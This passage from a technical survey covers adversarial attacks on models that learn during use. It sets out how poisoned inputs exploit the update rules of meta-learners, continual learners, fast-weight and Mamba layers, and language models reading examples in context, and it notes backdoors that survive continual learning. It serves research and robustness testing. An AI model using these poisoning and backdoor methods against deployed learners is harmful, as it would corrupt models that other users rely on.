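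The left side is the slope of a slightly blurred version of the score, with $\sigma$ setting the amount of blur. The right side contains no derivative, so the update can include thresholds, random numbers or thousands of steps.

The one-parameter model shows why this needs many samples. With an input of 2, $\sigma = 0.01$ and only two noise values, +1 and −1, the formula's average is the same calculation as the earlier finite-difference check and gives the true slope of 0.06. But the +1 sample alone gives 2.06 (a loss of 0.0206 divided by 0.01). Most of each sample comes from the size of the score, not its slope, and that part cancels only across many samples.

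### Why a table is immune

Lu and colleagues proved that such messages cannot influence a learner that stores its behaviour in a table, with a separate entry for every combination of situation and message. Suppose two copies of the learner are trained with different message functions. Each situation always arrives with the same message, so each copy uses only one entry per situation. If a situation's entries all start out equal whatever the message, the two copies initially behave identically. They then meet the same situations and rewards with the same probabilities and make the same changes, so they continue to behave identically after every update.

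The adversary's influence on training must therefore come from *function approximation*. A neural network uses the same weights for all situations, so learning about one changes its behaviour in others. A second result shows that a learner guaranteed to find the best behaviour in any such environment will still find it, though the messages may slow it down greatly. Both proofs assume that the message function never changes. If it changed after training, a table-based learner would look up entries it had never trained.

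### What the adversary achieved

The experiments used three simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm) and a small version of the video game Breakout. In the pole task, the agent received four numbers from the task itself and two from the adversary. Agents that trained with the adversary's messages learned far worse than agents that received zeros or random messages. When Lu and colleagues reversed the adversary's goal, the resulting "ally" helped agents learn faster.

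They traced the harm to interference inside the network. In the pole task under the adversary, the weight changes an agent learned from the early part of an attempt worked against those it learned from the end, whereas under the ally the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions.

Lu and colleagues compared their attack with an older method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains the adversary alongside the agent so that the adversary can react as the agent learns. They also let this adversary send random and changing messages. It still did less harm than their attack in the pole task, because it didn't account for how the agent would develop, and the agent eventually learned to ignore the messages.

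In another experiment, the adversary took control of agents after training. The outer loop jointly optimised one message function for use during training and another for use afterwards. The arm, for example, had to reach for the adversary's target instead of its own. In a single attempt on a previously unseen agent, the second function scored nearly as well as an agent trained directly to pursue the adversary's goal. In the pendulum task, the first function had made different agents respond to the messages strongly and in much the same way.

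### What a fast simulator assumes

Evolution strategies worked here only because training an agent took so little time. Lu and colleagues ran the environment, the agent and its learning entirely on graphics processors, training 8,192 agents at once on a single processor. One run for the pole task trained 8,388,608 agents from scratch over 1,024 rounds. It took two hours on four processors, or 3.4 milliseconds of processor time per agent. The same number of simulations would take 971 processor-days if simulating a victim's updates took ten seconds, and over 950 processor-years if it took an hour.

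The attacker also needs to know how the victim is trained in order to simulate it. It never sees the victim's parameters, but it practises on agents with the same learning algorithm, network, settings and task. The victims in the tests differed from these practice agents only in their random numbers. The results therefore show that the attack transfers between runs of one training procedure, but not that it would work on a victim with a different network or learning rate. Surrogates usually differ from their victims in ways like these.

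The attackers in this section trade one kind of access for another:

| Attacker | Access to the update rule | Sees the current parameters? | Knowledge of future inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Formula | Can calculate them | Complete |
| Zhang and colleagues, planning | Formula | Yes | Estimated from the past |
| Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A copy to practise on | Yes | Estimated from the past |
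| Margiotta and colleagues, greedy | One simulated step at a time | Yes | Estimated from the past |
| Lu and colleagues | Millions of complete training runs | No | A simulator of the environment |

A developer testing their own adapting model usually has the update rule, the parameters and recorded traffic, so they can use the methods above that need less computation. Evolution strategies make sense when the update is too long or irregular to differentiate but quick to run.

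### Continual learners in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still listed gradual poisoning over many learning cycles as a subject for future research. Later that year *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* called the poisoning of *continual learners*, models that learn tasks one after another, largely unexplored. Most standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is bad, which fits poorly when a model learns from one task at a time and an attacker may control most of that task's data.

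Theory has since begun to separate what an attacker can do from what no attacker can do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, start from the same control problem and look for a ceiling on the damage. Each input is poisoned with probability $\epsilon$, and the attacker may choose it after seeing everything so far. For any function $h$ of the parameters, the long-run average of the attacker's objective $\ell$ is at most

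$$\sup_{\theta,\,a}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta')\big] - h(\theta) + \ell(\theta)\Big\},$$

where $\theta'$ is the state after the next update. In the one-number learner, let honest inputs average 0, let the attacker's go up to 1, and let $\ell$ be $\theta$ itself. With $h(\theta) = 10\theta$, the expected value of $h(\theta')$ is $9\theta + \epsilon a$, all the terms in $\theta$ cancel, and the bound is $\epsilon$. However cleverly the attacker plans, poisoning 5% of the inputs can't hold $\theta$ above 0.05 on average. Finding a useful $h$ is the hard part. Bose and colleagues managed it for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, and leave deep networks to future work.

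Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied learners that fit each new task while paying a penalty for moving away from their earlier parameters. They found learning problems in which no choice of penalty can guarantee convergence if the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and pushes the data in a consistent direction. The learner can't distinguish such a push from a real change in the world, which it is meant to adapt to. Noise without a consistent direction is less dangerous because it averages out unless its size grows in step with the number of tasks. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however severely, a learner that detects and discards suspicious updates can still converge. Hu and Duan proved the positive results for linear regression.

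In their experiments, poisoning 10 of 100 tasks slowed learning in a pre-trained image model that updated only its last layer, but accuracy stayed steady enough to hide the attack. A learner that rehearsed stored clean examples coped with these occasional attacks better than an ordinary penalty-based one, but did much worse when the attacker added noise frequently.

Whether early damage lasts depends on what follows it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong answer, faded as the model learned new tasks. It also describes backdoors designed to survive, which are placed in parts of the network that change little during learning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a related pattern in language models trained in several stages. The effect of early poisoning disappeared when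 a later stage was clean, but persisted when the attacker had poisoned that stage too. A test that follows one poisoned batch with clean data therefore measures how well a learner recovers from a single attack, and may be a poor guide to what an attacker who keeps sending inputs can do.

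## Attacking learners whose update rule was itself trained

Tent, Test-Time Training and most of the other models discussed so far use an update rule chosen by hand. Some learners instead get part of their update rule by training on many small tasks or long texts, so that their updates in use will be helpful. This training usually produces an update that an attacker can differentiate. It can also give two copies of the same design different update rules, which makes attacks harder to transfer between them.

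### Three kinds of trained update

MAML trains only its starting point $\phi_0 = \theta$. In use it takes ordinary gradient steps on the support set $D$, $\phi_{j+1} = \phi_j - \alpha \nabla L(\phi_j, D)$. Other few-shot learners take no gradient steps in use. A trained network $g$ reads the support set and returns the classifier's parameters in one pass, $\psi = g(D)$. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022), which perturbs the support sets of such learners, gives VERSA and CNAPs as examples. Prototypical networks are simpler. A network $h$ turns each image into a list of features, and the parameters for class $c$ are the average over its $n$ support images,

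$$\psi_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i),$$

so that a query gets the class with the nearest average.

Some sequence models contain layers that rewrite *fast weights* as they read. Trained projections turn each token, a small piece of text or image, into a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The layer contains a small network $f_W$ that acts as its memory. It writes to this memory with a gradient step and reads from it by applying the network:

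$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_W \ell\big(f_{W_{t-1}}(k_t), v_t\big), \qquad o_t = f_{W_t}(q_t).$$

Training sets the projections, the starting weights and often a rule for choosing the step size $\eta_t$.

### Why training leaves the attacker a gradient

To train such a learner end to end, the developers compute a metagradient with respect to the trained parameters $\theta$. An attacker needs one with respect to an input $x$. For updated parameters $\phi$, the two are

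$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x}.$$

The attacker's gradient and the training gradient start from the same factor and go back through the same operations. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes differentiating through the update during training, and Cai and colleagues differentiate through many earlier writes, including the gradient computation inside each one. An attacker with the trained parameters should therefore be able to do the same, using roughly as much compute per attack step as one training step. This is an inference from how developers build these learners, and no published experiment has tested it across all three kinds.

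The inference holds only for rules trained by backpropagation, since evolution strategies can train an update that has no useful derivative. First-order MAML is a partial exception because its training doesn't compute second derivatives, so an attacker may have to add code to compute them.

The gradient could still be hard to use. Over a long sequence it can vanish or explode. *KDA+* (2026) traces instability in one recent memory layer, GDN-2, to an update that can amplify the stored state. Gates, which control how much a layer writes or forgets, can also block the gradient. For example, a logistic gate with an input of 8 is 99.97% open, and its slope is only 0.0003. Quantisation, which rounds weights to a few digits, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker could ignore the rounding on the backward pass, as BPDA does.

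The rule in use may also differ from the one in training. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) adds fast weights to released language models such as Llama-3.1-8B. In training, the model sums one simple write per token, but in use it solves a single regression over up to the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. Both rules are differentiable, but an attacker who simulates the training rule gets the gradient of an update that the model does not make in use.

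### Altering a few support images

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, tested this kind of gradient on few-shot image classifiers. Each task had five classes with five support images per class, and the attacker could alter some of the 25 images but not their labels. On Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark of small colour photographs, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attacker knew the trained learner completely but did not see the queries.

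The attack uses the clean support images in place of the queries. In each of 100 rounds, it adapts the learner to the altered support set, measures the adapted model's loss on the clean set, and moves each altered image along the sign of the gradient. To choose which images to alter, it tries each one separately, keeps the most damaging, and then adds further images one at a time in the same way. Choosing ten images this way takes 205 separate searches.

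The table shows MAML's percentage accuracy on unseen, unaltered Mini-ImageNet queries by the number of gradient steps it takes on the support set.

| Support images altered | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| None, but adapting from random weights | 23.4 | 23.4 | 27.5 |

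Ten altered images removed the whole benefit of MAML's training, and in the one-step case they pushed accuracy below the 20% expected from guessing. Random noise within the same limit lowered accuracy by about one point at most. These figures cover only tasks on which the clean learner scored above 55%.

Handwritten characters from the Omniglot benchmark were harder to attack, although the attacker could change each pixel by 30% of its range. Altering one image lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, while altering ten lowered it from about 99% to between 61% and 64%.

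In a second experiment, the attacker altered images of one class to make the learner fail on another. This worked against MAML, most clearly with one gradient step, and against SNAIL, a network that reads the support examples and the query as one sequence. It had almost no effect on prototypical networks, partly because the average they compute for cats depends only on cat images. Altered dog images could still move the dog average towards the cats, but the attack evidently could not move it far enough.

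Xu and colleagues report that attacking MAML requires second derivatives, while ordinary gradients are enough for SNAIL and prototypical networks. This matches the update formulas, because only MAML's contains a gradient, which the attack has to differentiate again.

### Do few examples and few steps make poisoning easier?

Xu and colleagues conclude that meta-learned models are more vulnerable to poisoning because they adapt to few examples in few steps. Their experiments do not test whether the number of examples matters, since every task had 25 support images. One altered image was therefore always 4% of the data, far more than most attacks on training sets control. They also did not compare these models with an ordinary classifier poisoned under the same limits.

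With five altered Mini-ImageNet images, the loss of accuracy shrank from 37.7 points at one update step to 25.9 at ten. It hardly changed with ten altered images (47.1 to 43.7) or on Omniglot (37.6 to 37.5). The attack used 100 rounds in every case, but a longer chain of updates may be harder to optimise through, so some of the apparent robustness could come from a weaker search.

Extra steps need not weaken the effect of an altered example, because the learner reuses it at every step. In the one-parameter model at $x = 2$, ten updates left the final weight almost as sensitive to the input as one update did.

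Theory gives some support to the argument about steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, analyse simplified transformers in which each layer acts as one gradient step on the examples in the context. They prove that deeper models, which take more and finer steps, better resist misleading but correctly labelled examples. In one test on real language models, a 12-layer GPT-2 changed its answer after a misleading true sentence appeared twice, while the 24-layer version took eight repetitions and the 36-layer version eleven. Those models also differ in size, so depth may not be the cause. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, found that extra layers did not consistently improve robustness against optimised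 changes to the examples.

### Fast-weight layers from 2024 to 2026

Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2024 design that moved test-time training inside a layer. The layer's memory is a set of weights that an online learner updates. These layers share the name "test-time training" with the image classifiers of Sun and colleagues, but they are a different target for attack. *Lethean Attack* (2020) reduced the older kind of model to coin-flip accuracy with a short sequence of inputs, but this result does not carry over to the newer fast-weight layers.

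The simplest such memory is a matrix $S$ that returns $S^\top q$ for a query $q$. Zhang, Ta and colleagues show that two common designs are single gradient steps on different losses. *Linear attention* without its usual normalisation adds each new pair to the memory, while the *delta rule* first subtracts what the memory already returns for that key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \eta\,k_t v_t^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \eta\,k_t\big(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top.$$

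Suppose the memory holds the value 1 under the key (1, 0), and an attacker's token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value −1. With $\eta = 1$, linear attention returns 0.4 for the key (1, 0). The delta rule returns 0.04, so the attacker has nearly erased the stored value without matching its key. If the two keys were at right angles, the stored value would not change.

Large keys can also make the delta rule unstable. Each write multiplies the old content in the key's direction by $1 - \eta\|k\|^2$. At $\eta = 1$, a key of length 1 erases that content, and a key of length 2 multiplies it by −3. *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (2025) trained DeltaNet, a delta-rule model, to classify handwritten digits one pixel at a time, and the model's accuracy fell quickly when the pixel values were scaled up. The test used scaling and random corruption, with no attacker. Zhang, Ta and colleagues avoid the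 problem by dividing the step size by the squared length of the key.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a deeper network $M$ as the memory and add momentum and forgetting:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t.$$

In this formula $S_t$ is the momentum, $\theta_t$ the step size and $\alpha_t$ the fraction that the memory forgets. Momentum lets one surprising token keep changing the memory after the model has read it. At a constant $\eta_t = 0.9$, with no forgetting and no further gradients, the token's total effect is ten times that of its first step. The gates depend on the input, so an attacker's token also influences how strongly the layer writes it and how much of the older material survives. An attack that treats the gates as constants would miss this influence.

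In *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025), Zhang, Bi and colleagues update the weights once per chunk of at least 2,048 tokens, because updating after every few tokens uses graphics processors poorly. Their preferred optimiser, Muon, makes the patterns in the combined gradient roughly equal in strength, and the layer then rescales its weights. An attacker therefore gains little by making the whole gradient larger. Muon could still help an attacker whose tokens change the weights in a direction that the rest of the chunk hardly affects.

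Processing text in chunks also shortens the chain of updates the attacker must differentiate through. The language models of Cai and colleagues read 32,768 tokens in eight chunks and update their memory only seven times, since the last chunk needs no write. But one version splits the memory into blocks and sends each token to the block with the highest score. This choice is discrete, so the gradient doesn't show what would happen if a token went to a different block. All layers share the memory, so altering a token in one chunk can also affect an early layer in the next, through what a deeper layer wrote.

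These models combine fast weights with ordinary attention over nearby tokens. To test the fast weights alone, a tester has to place the query in a later chunk, far enough from the altered passage that attention can't carry information between them, even through several layers. The tester can also check the result by switching off writes to the fast weights during the altered passage.

The loss inside the layer is a poor target for an attack. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reversed the sign of the inner gradient, so that each update increased the inner loss, and the models did about as well as before on language and image tasks. Maximising the inner loss may therefore do no harm, so an attacker has to compute the gradient from the model's final answer instead.

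### The missing attacks, and the nearest case

No published attack appears to optimise inputs against trained test-time-training or Titans layers, and their robustness is unknown. A gradient is available, but that does not show how much damage an attacker could do with it.

The closest evidence concerns Mamba, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. Its state follows $h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$, where the current token helps to set both matrices. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that a short run of tokens can shrink the old state geometrically while adding a large contribution to the new one. Mamba's update is not a gradient step on a memory network, but its successor Mamba-2 is mathematically close to linear attention.

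The researchers asked true-or-false questions about a scientific abstract that appeared before the harmful phrase. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters answered 61.5% correctly without the phrase, and five of seven hand-written phrases lowered this by 5.0 to 8.1 points, much of its small margin over guessing. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, stayed almost perfect, but unlike Mamba it had extra training to follow instructions. Jamba, a larger model that mixes Mamba layers with attention, also stayed almost perfect with these phrases.

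Their optimised attack used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient. It made the first layer's state almost independent of the earlier text, yet most of the resulting phrases did less harm than the hand-written ones. Targeting activity in a middle layer worked better. An end-to-end gradient might find a still better target, but the attacker would have to turn a continuous direction into actual tokens, a difficulty that does not arise with images.

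### Altered examples in a context

A transformer can learn a task from examples in its input without changing any weights. Anwar and colleagues studied this with regression. Each prompt held 40 pairs of a 20-number input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, all following one hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the label of a query $q$. A one-layer linear transformer trained on such prompts behaves like a single gradient step:

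$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^\top \Gamma q,$$

where $M$ is the number of examples and training sets the matrix $\Gamma$. The prediction is linear in every label, so an attacker can change one label to produce any chosen answer, except in the unlikely case that $x_i^\top\Gamma q$ is zero.

The theorem sets no limit on how extreme that label may be. Suppose each input is +1 or −1, the true rule is $y = 2x$, $\Gamma = 1$ and the query is 1, so the correct answer is 2. To force the answer −3 by altering one example at $x = 1$, the attacker needs the label −18 if there are four examples and −198 if there are forty. The label needed here depends only on the share of examples altered, so it is −48 for one altered example in ten and for each of four in forty.

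Anwar and colleagues saw the same pattern in eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers, which have no such formula and were attacked by gradient descent. Longer contexts helped when the number of altered examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed. This is the best available evidence on whether having few examples makes poisoning easier, and it suggests that it does because each altered example is a larger share of the total. Altering the input of one example was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, while attacks on labels usually had to alter several.

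Examples computed from the one-step formula disturbed GPT-2-type models but did not produce the chosen answer, which suggests that these models do not run plain gradient descent. Attacks transferred easily between small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, but much less easily between larger ones. A surrogate with the target's architecture and training recipe may therefore have learned a different update rule, so a failed transfer attack is only weak evidence that the target is robust.

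### Does it count as an update if no weight changes?

The difference between changing weights and reading a context can be only one of description. *Vision-TTT* (2026) gives a proof for a fast-weight layer that starts from $W = 0$ and takes one batch gradient step of size ½ on the squared error. The step leaves $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, so the layer returns

$$Wq = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q),$$

which is linear attention over the stored examples. One implementation changes a weight matrix and the other keeps a list, but every input has the same effect on the answer.

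In-context learning has an update rule, because the stored context is a state that each new input changes. What it learns is unusually short-lived. *ATLAS* (2025) uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" for its own fast-weight memory, because what is learned normally doesn't carry over once the memory is cleared. Ouyang and colleagues likewise restore the original weights after each prompt.

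The whole context is also the input to a model with fixed parameters, so the same attack is also a static adversarial example. Which description is more useful depends on who wrote each part of the context. If one person supplies both the examples and the query, the attack is ordinary evasion. If the attacker supplies a document and someone else asks an unaltered question about it, the harm passes through the model's state, and a tester should measure it as an update attack whose effect ends with the conversation.

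## Comparing update attacks with static adversarial examples

Finding an input that exploits a model's update usually takes more computation and knowledge than finding a static adversarial example. The extra effort may gain the attacker nothing, because a static example also changes any model that learns from it. Researchers who compared the two attacks directly got different results, depending on how the model learns and what the attacker knows.

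| | Static adversarial example | Update attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Whoever relies on the answer to the altered input | Anyone whose unaltered input meets the changed model |
| How long the effect lasts | One answer | One batch, one session, or until a reset or later updates undo it |
| What the attacker must know | The parameters, or a similar model | Often also the update rule, the current state and roughly what other users send |
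| Cost per attack | One forward and backward pass per search step | From about the same, for shared batch statistics, to thousands of passes per input |
| Transfer to other models | Often good | Mixed, and poor in the most direct test |
| What a detector could see | An altered input, whose answer often changes if the image is rotated or flipped | Altered inputs, which the model may classify correctly, and drift in its parameters, statistics or accuracy on trusted images |

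The cost row can mislead because a static attack has to be repeated for every wrong answer. An update attack that takes fifty times the computation of one static attack still uses less computation per wrong answer if it causes more than fifty wrong answers.

### A joint attack and a cheap baseline

The most direct comparison comes from few-shot learning. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) altered support images in two ways and measured the damage to unaltered queries. Their main target was Simple CNAPs, in which a trained network uses the support set to compute a scale and a shift for each channel of a ResNet-18 feature extractor. The classifier then assigns each query to the class with the nearest average feature vector, as a prototypical network does.

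The first attack, *adversarial support poisoning*, optimises the altered support images together, through the learner's adaptation. If $g$ turns support images $x$ and labels $y$ into classifier parameters, the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L\big(f(q;\, g(x+\delta,\, y)),\, y_q\big),$$

where $q$ is a set of *seed queries* that the attacker holds, with labels $y_q$. (Xu and colleagues had attacked few-shot learners through their adaptation two years earlier.)

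The second is the *swap attack*. The attacker lets the learner adapt to clean support images, holds the result fixed, and perturbs queries in the usual way:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L\big(f(q+\delta;\, g(x,\, y)),\, y_q\big).$$

The altered queries then go into the support set with their correct labels. This takes much less computation because the gradient never passes through $g$.

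In the white-box test, the attacker altered a fifth of the support images in every class and could change each pixel by up to 5% of its range. Both attacks used 100 steps of PGD. Oldewage and colleagues scored each attack on up to 50 query sets that did not overlap with the seed queries. The table shows the percentage of queries classified correctly for four of the ten datasets and the average over all ten.

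| Dataset | No attack | Swap, unseen queries | Joint, unseen queries | Joint, seed queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 42.8 | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 65.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of ten | 65.3 | 51.2 | 21.3 | 11.7 |

The joint attack did more damage on every dataset and cost the learner 44 points on average, compared with 14 for the swap.

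A classifier with a single feature shows one way the effects of altered images can combine. Suppose cats have the value 0 and dogs 10, so the boundary midway between the class averages is at 5. A swap attack that can move an image by 6 changes a cat to 6 and a dog to 4, so that each is misclassified. If it alters one image in five in each class, the averages become 1.2 and 8.8, and the boundary stays at 5. A joint attack can move both altered images upwards instead. The averages then become 1.2 and 11.2, the boundary moves to 6.2, and any dog with a value between 5 and 6.2 is classified as a cat. The swap attack also succeeds when the attacker controls every support image, because the cat average becomes 6 and the dog average 4, and the learner gets every typical query wrong.

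### Why the advantage did not transfer

Oldewage and colleagues then crafted images on one Simple CNAPs model and tested them on two others, both without the layers that scale and shift the feature extractor's channels. One used the same feature extractor as the original model, and the other used a second ResNet-18 trained on the same data under similar conditions. Each cell gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the joint attack, then under the swap.

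| What the attacker may alter | Surrogate | Same extractor, no adaptive layers | Second extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52–55 | 49–51 | 39–40 |
| All support images, without a real limit | 3.6 / 2.9 | 4.7 / 3.9 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
| All support images, by 30% of the pixel range | 3.2 / 4.9 | 4.6 / 4.0 | 10.2 / 9.0 |
| Half of them, by 30% of the pixel range | 3.6 / 6.6 | 32.7 / 28.2 | 28.9 / 29.9 |

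The joint attack was never clearly better on another model, even though the change of model was small. On ImageNet it was worse than the swap. With a limit of 10% of the pixel range, the joint attack reduced the surrogate's score from 54.1% to 16.0%, while the swap reduced it only to 50.9%. On the second extractor, which scored 45.7% without an attack, the joint attack reduced the score to 41.8% and the swap reduced it to 35.7%. A white-box test would therefore have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker without access to the target.

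Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for why the joint attack lost its lead in transfer. The first was a mismatch between the models, since different feature extractors draw different boundaries between classes. To test it, they relabelled the surrogate's support images with the target's predictions, which requires querying the target. With half of the CIFAR-100 support images altered, relabelling lowered the target's accuracy from 28.9% to 19.2% under the joint attack and from 29.9% to 21.4% under the swap. Mismatch therefore weakens transfer, but it weakens both attacks by similar amounts, so it can't explain the lost lead.

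The other explanation was overfitting, either to the surrogate or to the clean images in the support set. They tried three remedies:

- A *hot start* spent half of the search on an ordinary query attack and the rest on the joint one. On ImageNet this transferred slightly worse than the plain joint attack.
- Shuffling different clean images in and out of the support set during the search made no useful difference. When a fifth of the support images were altered, the target kept 51.7% accuracy under the joint attack and 48.4% under the swap.
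- Dropout randomly switched off the surrogate's adaptive layers during the search. The best version left the target at 26.5%, compared with 30.5% for the swap.

The paper treats the remaining differences as statistically insignificant, but its 95% intervals do not quite overlap for relabelling and for the best version of dropout. The joint attack may therefore keep an advantage of two to four points, which is small compared with the 30-point gap in the white-box test.

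The search may be part of the problem. On ImageNet, the joint attack left its surrogate more accurate with a perturbation limit of 30% of the pixel range (20.1% accuracy) than with a limit of 10%, which is a sign of a failed search.

None of the remedies involved crafting images on several different feature extractors at once. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes MetaPoison as a nested attack that transferred to a commercial service, and MetaPoison averaged over 24 surrogates. So the failure of a joint attack crafted on one surrogate doesn't show that every joint attack would fail.

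### When ordinary adversarial examples make good poison

The swap attack's success has a precedent in ordinary training. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used 250 steps of PGD against a fixed, cleanly trained network to alter every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 levels out of 255, keeping the correct labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 6.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.6% after training on clean images and 90.5% after training on images with random noise of the same size. The best of four methods designed for poisoning reduced accuracy to 19.9%. Those methods relied on heuristics, so the result doesn't show that static examples beat an exact metagradient.

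The poisoned images do damage because they keep their correct labels. An image of a dog that a network mistakes for a cat contains features that networks associate with cats. A new network trained on that image with the label "dog" learns to associate those features with dogs, and then misclassifies real cats. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the fixed network's wrong answers, the new network's accuracy rose to 75.7%. The attack also required poisoning nearly the whole training set. When a tenth of the images were clean, accuracy was 85.3%, slightly higher than the 82.3% from training on those clean images alone.

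Tent learns from its own predictions, without labels. If it misclassifies the altered dog as a cat, its update reinforces "cat". This case resembles the relabelled experiment and should do little harm. The benchmark by Su and colleagues is consistent with this account. It ran every attack for 40 steps of PGD and included ordinary adversarial examples, crafted only to raise the loss on the altered images themselves.

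| CIFAR-10-C, error on unpoisoned images (%) | No attack | Ordinary adversarial examples | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 18.6 | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Average of seven methods | 18.3 | 18.7 | 36.3 | 35.6 |

The ordinary examples did almost nothing, while inputs designed around the update doubled the average error. Su and colleagues explain this differently, saying that the ordinary examples have features far from those of benign images and tend to fall into one wrong class. Both effects may contribute. Against Tent, the choice of objective mattered more than up-to-date knowledge of the model. High-entropy images crafted on the outdated original model, without the penalty for unusual features, still raised Tent's error to 63.0%.

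The ranking changed on ImageNet-C, where ordinary adversarial examples were the strongest attack on CoTTA, raising its error from 63.0% to 68.8%. They also matched the strongest attack on ROID. A tester who leaves them out could therefore underestimate the worst-case error.

### Nine adaptive defences, tested again

Some defences use computation at test time to try to undo an attacker's perturbation. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defences in 2022. Seven clean up the incoming image and two adjust activity inside the network. The attacker is trying to get their own image misclassified, so these tests don't measure harm to other users, but they do show what happens when a tester ignores the test-time step.

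The table shows each defence's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and its running time relative to its underlying fixed model. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, or 2 for the activation-correcting defence.

| What the defence does | Reported (%) | Re-measured (%) | Fixed model underneath (%) | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in a late layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
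| Corrects activations layer by layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Attacks the incoming image itself | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Moves the image towards what a discriminator accepts as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Moves the image away from what a detector flags | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
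| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' own reproduction, whereas the designers reported about 50%. All nine defences were less robust than reported. Four made the fixed model worse, one had no effect, and the other four started from models with almost no robustness. Even with the largest gain, from 0 to 33.7%, that defence is much less robust than the adversarially trained fixed models in the same table.

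Attacks transferred from the fixed model were enough to show this for some defences. The defence that raises confidence in the first prediction almost never changes that prediction, so an image that fools the fixed model also fools the defended one. The defence seemed robust because it flattened the loss, which left gradient attacks with no direction to follow. An attack that used only the predicted label and made 10,000 queries left both versions at 66.6%.

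Other defences do move the image or its features, but not far enough to correct a confident mistake. They can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the image is already close to a decision boundary. A failed attack on a robust model often leaves the image close to a boundary, so perturbations that failed on the fixed model are worth trying against the defence. Against the differential-equation defence, transferring AutoAttack's output left 60.9% accuracy, because most of that output was clean images. Transferring the highest-loss perturbations, including those that had failed, left 52.2%. Chen and colleagues' result on DENT fits this pattern, since PGD on the fixed model came within a percentage point of the best attack.

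In other cases, testing only with transferred attacks would have been badly misleading. The detector-based defence was 56.0% accurate under transferred attacks but 43.8% accurate under an attack on the full system, compared with 49.3% for the fixed model. The transferred attacks therefore made the defence look like an improvement when it actually lowered accuracy. On photographed house numbers, the same defence scored 62.0% under transferred attacks and 29.1% under an attack on the full system. This was still better than the fixed model's 10.5%, but Croce and colleagues could get over 40% from standard adversarial training with no test-time step.

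Slow inference also makes testing slow. The defence that takes 518 times as long runs 110 forward and backward passes to clean one image, so an attack of 1,000 steps needs at least 110,000 passes. A developer who can't run that many may use a transferred attack instead and report a robustness figure that is far too high.

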